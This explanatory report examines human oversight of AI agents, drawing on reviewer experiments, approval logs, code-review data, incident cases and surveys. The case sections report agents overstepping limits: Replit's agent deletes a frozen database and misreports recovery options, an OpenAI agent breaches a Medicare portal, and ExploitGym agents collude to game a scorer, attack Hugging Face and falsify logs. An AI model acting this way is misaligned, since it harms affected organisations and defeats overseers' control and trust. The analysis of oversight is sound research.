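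In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, participants said they gave up reviewing when they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information, and clicked through familiar prompts. Logged approvals may therefore reflect fatigue as much as trust. Refusing requests didn't always restore control either. After one interviewee refused several, the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Some users turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and links 80 of them to automatic approval.

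### Feeling careful and catching the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people could miss an error by taking one of these shortcuts. Its 36 participants had at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language, and each used a coding agent on six short tasks for an imaginary fitness business. Participants could submit the agent's code only after it passed some automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

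Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an obvious fault that made the checks fail, along with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done.

The researchers recorded what participants typed, tested and looked at, and tracked their pulse and breathing. They separated three things that people usually lump together:

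- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running a test.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find the planted defect and fix it.

For the finance manager, these would be whether she believes the payment is in order, whether she opens the supplier's record, and whether she discovers that the new account belongs to a fraudster. A record of who reviewed each payment captures only the second, while a survey that asks executives how confident they are in their controls captures a version of the first.

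Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that merely follow one another | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
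| Put waiting-list requests in order | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class labels | Treats labels as different if their capitals differ | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Participants' success varied ninefold between tasks, but their average confidence varied by no more than 0.7 points. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, averaging 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones in the first round. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed.

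People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were little help in judging whether someone who answered 4 had checked more than someone else who answered 3.

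Few participants simply accepted the code, and in 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 cases the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects by a different route.

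The refund task shows why generic checks fail. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so any example without a refund gave the right result. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the full charge instead of zero. But she had to think of testing refunds, just as the finance manager has to think of phoning the supplier.

People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and spent a larger share of that time not typing. Eye movements and the body measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. Skill in Python was a better predictor. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. These results fit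 Bainbridge's view that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise, but they don't show that supervising erodes those skills.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. The improvement suggests that people can learn to supervise if they hear about their mistakes. In ordinary work they seldom hear so quickly, because an unnoticed error produces no feedback until, for example, an unpaid supplier calls.

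The benefit of a warning may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

The overall figure of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. It would have been far higher with six tasks like the refund one, and far lower with six like the overlapping classes. A clearer finding is that people's confidence was almost unrelated to which kind of defect they faced.

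### Supervisors who don't write software

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

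The people who wrote rules before the day began blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points lower than the people who were asked to approve every action and 14.5 points lower than the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

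With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, who faced 245 excessive actions in total, so about 60% of these went through. If the 20-point difference is taken at face value, roughly 40% also got past the people who approved every action individually.

The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to about 11, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent writing the rules was counted. The three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse. It does show that moving a decision into a policy achieves little if the policy requires the agent to ask the person later. The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents who require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope have adopted much the same rule.

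Participants in a simulation also lose nothing if the agent spends too much or reads a private message. In real use, they might refuse more often because their own money would be at stake, but other work might also distract them.

### From missed errors to failures in organisations

The experiments measured whether a person catches an error that the researchers know is there. How often an organisation fails depends on two other quantities as well:

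errors that get through = actions reviewed × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones the reviewer misses

Suppose the reviewer in the finance department with 3,000 invoices a year misses 61% of errors, as the Python programmers did. About two wrong payments would get through if there were three, and 183 if there were 300. The experiments don't show which case is more realistic, because the researchers decided how many errors to plant.

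The share of violations that reviewers catch probably also depends on how often violations occur. Hossain and colleagues note that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how often violations appear. A reviewer who has seen 999 correct payments may miss an error in the thousandth, even if she would have caught it in a 20-minute session where half the requests were bad. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how many violations real reviewers catch. They could also understate it, since a volunteer in a short experiment has less reason to be careful than an employee whose name is on the payment.

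It is also unclear how far the results apply to other jobs. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the Python experiment included only programmers, who have unusual advantages. They can run a test, compare two versions of a file line by line and often restore the old one. The finance manager can't test a bank account number or restore an earlier version of a payment. But an invoice is much shorter than a program, and one phone call can settle whether the account is genuine.

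Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations test their reviewers by planting errors in the agents' output and counting how many the reviewers catch. They propose that a missed error should prompt a break, a change of task or retraining, and also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. They warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff performance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

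## What activity records from working agents show

Activity records are logs that agents and the systems they use produce automatically, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They cover ordinary work, whereas experiments show how people supervise agents in a short session with planted errors. The records can show how often users let an agent act without approval, how often they interrupt it, how long it runs alone, how quickly reviewers finish, and how many agents exist.

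### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of the AI developer's own records. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a piece of code) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't reliably group these calls into sessions, so it analysed each one separately.

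By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

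The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that the fall came from a rush of new users and the end of holiday hobby projects.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Of all actions, 0.8% looked irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that the model sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so it treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some oversight, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work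 later, where Anthropic can't see it.

### Lost oversight or a different kind of oversight?

Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Sheridan's terms, experienced users have moved to monitoring and intervening. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

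A more worrying explanation is that people get tired of the prompts and stop looking. Someone who already clicks "approve" by habit loses little oversight by switching the prompts off. The rise in interruptions is evidence against this explanation, but weaker evidence than it first seems, because some interruptions come from impatience rather than oversight. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

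The two trends also don't show that the same people stop approving actions by hand and interrupt more. Each trend is an average over all users with a given amount of experience, so the extra interruptions could come mostly from people who still approve actions by hand. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, and may have worked differently from the start. The trends cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

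By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes more interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer among staff as a sign that the agent needs less help. Both may be true, but then an interruption rate can't indicate good or bad oversight without some measure of results. The most useful measure would be the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time, with and without automatic approval, but calculating it would require finding the harmful actions first.

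Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or take a different form in fields where an agent's output is harder to check than code.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

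The company reached that point in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. That calculation uses the 564 developers with at least three active months. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use at the level reached by April 2026 multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

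Total volume grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting code, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table combines the growth in volume with He and colleagues' approximate shares for each kind of review. It uses a baseline of 100 pull requests in early 2025, which gives 310 in April 2026.

| Human review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Count before | Count by April 2026 |
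|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Someone approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI review tools did much of the remaining review, covering 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

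Over the same period, the usual signs of trouble changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after an AI-labelled change, the developer who made it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

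These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show that review remained as good as it was. More lenient reviewers pass more changes, so the merge rate can hold steady even if review gets worse. Silent defects, like those that most of the Python programmers missed, lead to no reverts until someone notices them. The records don't prove that review got worse either. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, half of all changes were already approved that way before the target existed, and the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people would have missed.

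### Does AI-written code get less review?

At this company, changes got less human review as volume grew, whether or not they were written by AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-labelled changes were as likely as others to get a human review.

Public code shows a similar pattern, though the main figures conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public repositories of 224 organisations and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate for changes without traces of AI stayed at about 80% throughout. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The rate was far lower among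 what the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, falling below 30%, or to 40% in repositories active throughout. But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents could have lowered it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing unreviewed, whether an agent or a person had written it. That study computes a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few huge projects can't dominate the result. Projects that did skip reviews were selective, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but 25% of agents' bug fixes. An organisation would likewise learn more from which of its changes go unreviewed than from the overall share.

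### Override rates and review times

Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI treats very low override rates and very short review times as signs that people are approving without scrutiny. An override rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. Both measures are attractive because companies can compute them from approval logs, but they are easy to misread.

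The override rate mixes the agent's quality with the reviewer's:

override rate = share wrong × share of wrong ones caught + share right × share of right ones refused

An override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 200 payments in a month and two are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses those two, for an override rate of 1%, but a reviewer who refuses two good payments at random also has a rate of 1%. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 0%, as does a perfect reviewer in a month without wrong payments. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate in connection with Claude Code's permission requests. Whether that is too high depends on how many requests deserved a refusal, which an approval log doesn't record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors,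 which would supply that number.

Short review times are better evidence of inadequate review when they are physically implausible, such as two seconds to check a supplier's bank account. Short but plausible times are ambiguous, partly because most systems record how long a change waited, not how long anyone spent reading it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes by all five agents it examined merged faster on average than people's, yet changes by four of the five drew more comments. Simpler tasks could explain some of the speed.

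Overall times can also improve when human review has not become faster. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this threshold later fell. But for pull requests on which a person had commented, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had become faster overall because more changes bypassed human review, but a manager who saw only the overall time might have thought the reviewers had caught up.

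### How many agents are there?

Most counts of agents come from companies that sell agents or tools to secure them, and each count describes that seller's customers. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* reports that more than 80% of the 500 largest US companies had active agents in November 2025. It covers agents made with Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, two Microsoft products for people who don't program. An agent counts as active if it is deployed and, within 28 days, at least one user engaged with it or it ran at least once on its own, so a company with a single agent that one employee tried once counts the same as a company with thousands in daily use. The figure also includes agents that only respond to a user's prompts, some of which may be closer to chatbots than to the invoice agent.

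Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) applies a similar test to a somewhat different set of products between June 2025 and June 2026. Manufacturing, banking and software remained among the industries with the most active agents, and automotive and healthcare were among the fastest-growing, but the paper doesn't give a total number of active agents. *Microsoft Q3 FY26 Earnings*, a blog's summary of the company's results, mentions tens of millions of agents under management at tens of thousands of companies. If that is right, the average company has about a thousand agents, far more than anyone could follow individually.

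Salt Security, which sells protection for the interfaces between programs, tracks the infrastructure that connects agents to tools and data. Its *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) found infrastructure for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections, in 16.7% of customer environments in January 2026 and 21.6% in August. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes the population as "hundreds of customer environments", separate from the 380-odd people who answered the Salt report's questionnaire. Customers of a security company aren't typical of all companies, and an environment with this infrastructure may have one agent or many.

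Better detection may also explain some of the increase. In March, between the two measurements, Salt Security (2026) launched a platform that continuously searches for agents and MCP servers, and it doesn't say whether it used the same detection method in both months. But use of the protocol certainly grew. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP tool calls through OpenAI reached 98 times their January level by August. The traffic that an organisation's reviewers have to deal with can multiply even when the number of environments with a connection grows by less than a third.

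### What the records leave out

Activity records miss any agent that nobody has connected to a logging system. The company studied by He and colleagues paid for its developers' tools and kept detailed usage logs, but the logs still missed some AI use. They showed 113 of the 564 developers never using AI, yet 36 of those 113 had submitted at least one pull request that the company itself had labelled as AI-made. An organisation with agents it doesn't know about should expect to miss more, because it never set out to record them.

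A log also records what an agent did, but not whether anyone had authorised it. Salt reports that 95.8% of the attack attempts it analysed came from authenticated sources, meaning accounts with valid credentials. It adds that these sources are increasingly rogue agents, but doesn't say how many were. Valid credentials don't show whether an action was authorised, because an agent uses the same credentials whether it follows its instructions or exceeds them.

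To classify the bearings payment as out of scope, someone would need the department's rule about new accounts as well as the log.

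## What case reports and public incident collections show

In a case report, somebody who knew the agent's instructions can explain what it was supposed to do, which a log doesn't show. The four cases below are unusually well documented, and in each the company behind the agent has confirmed the main facts. Two happened in ordinary work, and the other two involved agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training or testing.

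### A database that could be restored

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. This is the deletion that Stix and colleagues disagree about with Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

Lemkin was working with the agent himself, and by 18 July he was posting about the deletion. The agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. In his own post, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, he wrote more bluntly that Replit was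 wrong and the rollback worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to write to the production database. Masad's first change replaces that instruction with a limit on the agent's permissions. Lemkin knew what the agent had done, but his first information about whether he could undo it came from the same agent, and it was false. If he had believed the agent's statement about the rollback, he would have given up on data he could restore.

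### Advice that an employee followed

*Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, by Mann for the news site The Information, reported that an agent at Meta had acted without approval and that sensitive company and user data had become visible to employees with no right to see it. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident, which became public in March 2026.

A person exposed the data in the Meta incident, although the word "rogue" suggests that the agent did so by itself. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* retells how an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent replied without permission, and an employee exposed the data by following its advice, which was wrong. SecurityBrief New Zealand gives a slightly different version, in which the exposure began with a routine query to an internal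 agent, but a person still carried out the harmful step.

The exposure lasted about two hours and set off a "Sev 1" alert, Meta's label for a serious incident. Meta said the data never left the company, though closing off access couldn't undo whatever staff had already read.

The agent's out-of-scope action was posting a reply. A rule that agents need approval before they change access to data would not have helped, because the agent didn't change any access itself. Oversight failed at judging, because the employee had every opportunity to stop but either didn't check the advice or couldn't tell that it was wrong. A check on any large change to data access, whoever suggested it, would have been more likely to catch this one.

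### Eighty-three days

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

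Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed. Some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), date the breach to 18 June, because it happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still the 18th in time zones further west.

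| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
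| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security bodies hear of it | 92 |

Neither organisation noticed the breach as it happened. OpenAI found it later, when it reviewed what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs after discovering that its agents had attacked another company in July. Services Australia did not find the breach itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

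Nobody told the agency about the breach for 83 days. Detection took at most 54 of those days, and OpenAI chose to wait for the remaining 29 or more. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff saw the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The email notifying the agency went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half.

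OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. OpenAI was assessing its own agent, but Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, written after the government had finished its own review, mentions no contrary finding. Nobody could take back the data the agent had retrieved, so the agency could only repair the portal. For the twelve weeks before the agency heard of the weakness, anyone else who found it could also have entered the portal.

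Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is encouraging compared with 83 days, but the evidence is Kwon's own account of a single case. The prime minister was also angry by then, and that pressure, as well as the new alarm, may explain the faster alert.

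### What outsiders could learn from the logs

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

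Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of events from records of the incident. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a fault in the test. They worked together to get a passing score anyway, and on 11 July this led to an attack on Hugging Face in which about 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In the transcripts, the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their tasks.

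Hugging Face's own records might show an intrusion, but they could hardly have revealed the broken tasks that preceded it. A company that knew only about the intrusion might tighten its network limits and keep giving agents impossible tasks.

The logs also show that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents' runs and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about a sixth to almost a half, but even a sixth would mean that one agent's plans influenced work far beyond its own task.

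Even with access to the logs, the researchers had plenty of room for error. OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and supplied broader data after they pointed out gaps. They didn't learn until the last visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. They also delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Logs are much weaker evidence if agents can alter them, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale.

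OpenAI chose the period and questions for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, could remove any non-public information, and limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They also say that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. On the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared, one reader blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

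The researchers' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so their report can't explain why nobody at the company noticed for days. METR has since argued for deeper inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what these should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

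Neither OpenAI case shows how often agents misbehave in organisations that adopt them, because both settings have little in common with, for example, a finance department that runs one agent on supplier invoices. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of a public product, and the ExploitGym agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible. Even within that test, 700 out of 1,200 is not the share of agents that misbehaved, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

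### How the collections build their entries

Two public sources collect cases of this kind. The AI Incident Database numbers each incident and accepts submissions through its website, and its editors add notes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that attaches news articles to each entry. An AI system writes the monitor's summaries and its explanations of why an event is included, and the OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views.

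The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It also labels entries by industry, people affected, type of harm and the system's task. Both collections are built from events that somebody has already made public, not from a sample of organisations that were each checked for incidents.

The term "AI incident" covers much more than agents acting out of scope. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1228*, a former contractor of an Australian state agency reportedly uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT containing personal and health information about up to 3,000 people. The contractor, rather than an AI agent, acted out of scope. The editors word the claims cautiously and give a dated timeline. The OECD's monitor also includes service failures. *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) concerns an outage that drew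 just over 250 complaints. *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) concerns about four hours of failed uploads, with no reported harm beyond inconvenience. That entry is dated 11 May but places the outage on 11 June, so anyone counting events by month would need to check the news articles.

The automatic text can also change what a case seems to show. The explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) leaves out the employee who followed the agent's advice. A researcher who relied on these two entries would wrongly classify the first case as irreversible and the second as the work of an agent alone.

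### When a survey becomes an entry

One of the monitor's entries, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents*, summarises news coverage of a 2026 report in which 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The OECD labels the entry a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage describes no specific case of harm caused by AI. It also says AI was involved only indirectly, although the entry's title attributes the surge to agents.

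The label is defensible under the monitor's definitions, but a total that combines incidents and hazards counts each entry once, so this survey result about many organisations has the same weight as the deletion of Lemkin's database.

The entry could also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Someone who cites both the 32% and the growing number of entries in the monitor may appear to have two independent sources, but the survey contributed to both. If a security company quoted the monitor's growth to introduce its next survey, the first survey would be part of the justification for the second. Cases can also influence survey answers. A manager who has read about Replit may look more closely at her own agents, or decide that an odd event from last spring was an incident after all.

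### From entries to rates

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Lemkin's experience shows that telling an agent to change nothing may not protect a database it has permission to delete. Other organisations can also test their own controls against the sequence of events. The finance department, for example, could check whether its agent can write to supplier records during a freeze, and whether anyone could restore those records without relying on the agent's advice.

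Counting cases is another matter. The number of entries in a collection is the result of several steps:

entries = out-of-scope actions × share noticed × share made public × share covered and recorded

Suppose agents take the same number of out-of-scope actions in two successive years, but in the second year companies notice twice as many of them, and twice as large a share of those becomes public. The number of publicly known out-of-scope actions would quadruple, even though agents took no more of them.

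| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those made public | 2% | 4% |
| Share of those covered and recorded | 50% | 50% |
| Entries | 10 | 40 |

The collection grows fourfold although the agents behave exactly as before. The opposite can happen too, if agents get worse while journalists lose interest.

The real cases suggest that these shares are neither high nor stable. The Medicare breach almost went unnoticed. Lemkin's case became public because he posted about it, and Meta's because a reporter found out about it. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to disclose breaches by their agents, a discretion that Australia now plans to remove. Lesser-known companies attract less attention. If the bearings manufacturer pays €8,400 to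 a fraudster, it has no reason to tell a newspaper, and few newspapers would print the story.

The number of incidents that come to light also depends on how much effort goes into searching for them. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, and that it is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times adds that the review goes back to November 2025. Many of these incidents would have stayed unknown without that search, and few adopters could afford anything like it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry that it had found none.

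A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of agents, tasks or organisations that could have had an incident. News reports don't provide one. OpenAI could provide one for its own agents, because it knows how many runs it has reviewed. Dividing the roughly 100 organisations it has notified by billions of runs gives a rate below one in ten million. But the review is unfinished, a run may last seconds or days, and the attack on Hugging Face would count as one organisation even though about 700 agents took part.

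## How many adopters report an incident with an AI agent

Researchers ask a few hundred organisations whether they have had an incident with an AI agent, usually in the past twelve months. The percentage that say yes is the incident share. Collections of news reports cannot provide this percentage because they do not include the total number of organisations.

The share of adopters reporting an incident with an AI agent varies widely between surveys. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) puts it at 19.5% of respondents. AvePoint, which sells data-management and security software, puts it at 88.4%, according to Enterprise DNA. The two surveys appeared within a year of each other, so the gap probably comes from differences in who was asked or what was counted.

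### Who asked whom

The earliest figures date from 2025. SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights, reported in May that 80% of companies had seen an AI agent do something unintended. In August, Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2025) covered a poll of 200 security leaders that the research firm OpinionRoute ran for 1Password, the password-manager company. Half acknowledged a confirmed or suspected cyber incident caused by AI or AI agents in the previous six months. The two figures measure different things, because an unintended action can be harmless and is not necessarily a cyber incident.

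The Cloud Security Alliance has since run two surveys on agent incidents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey reported in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and Token Security paid for the one reported in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Each sponsor wrote its questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed the answers.

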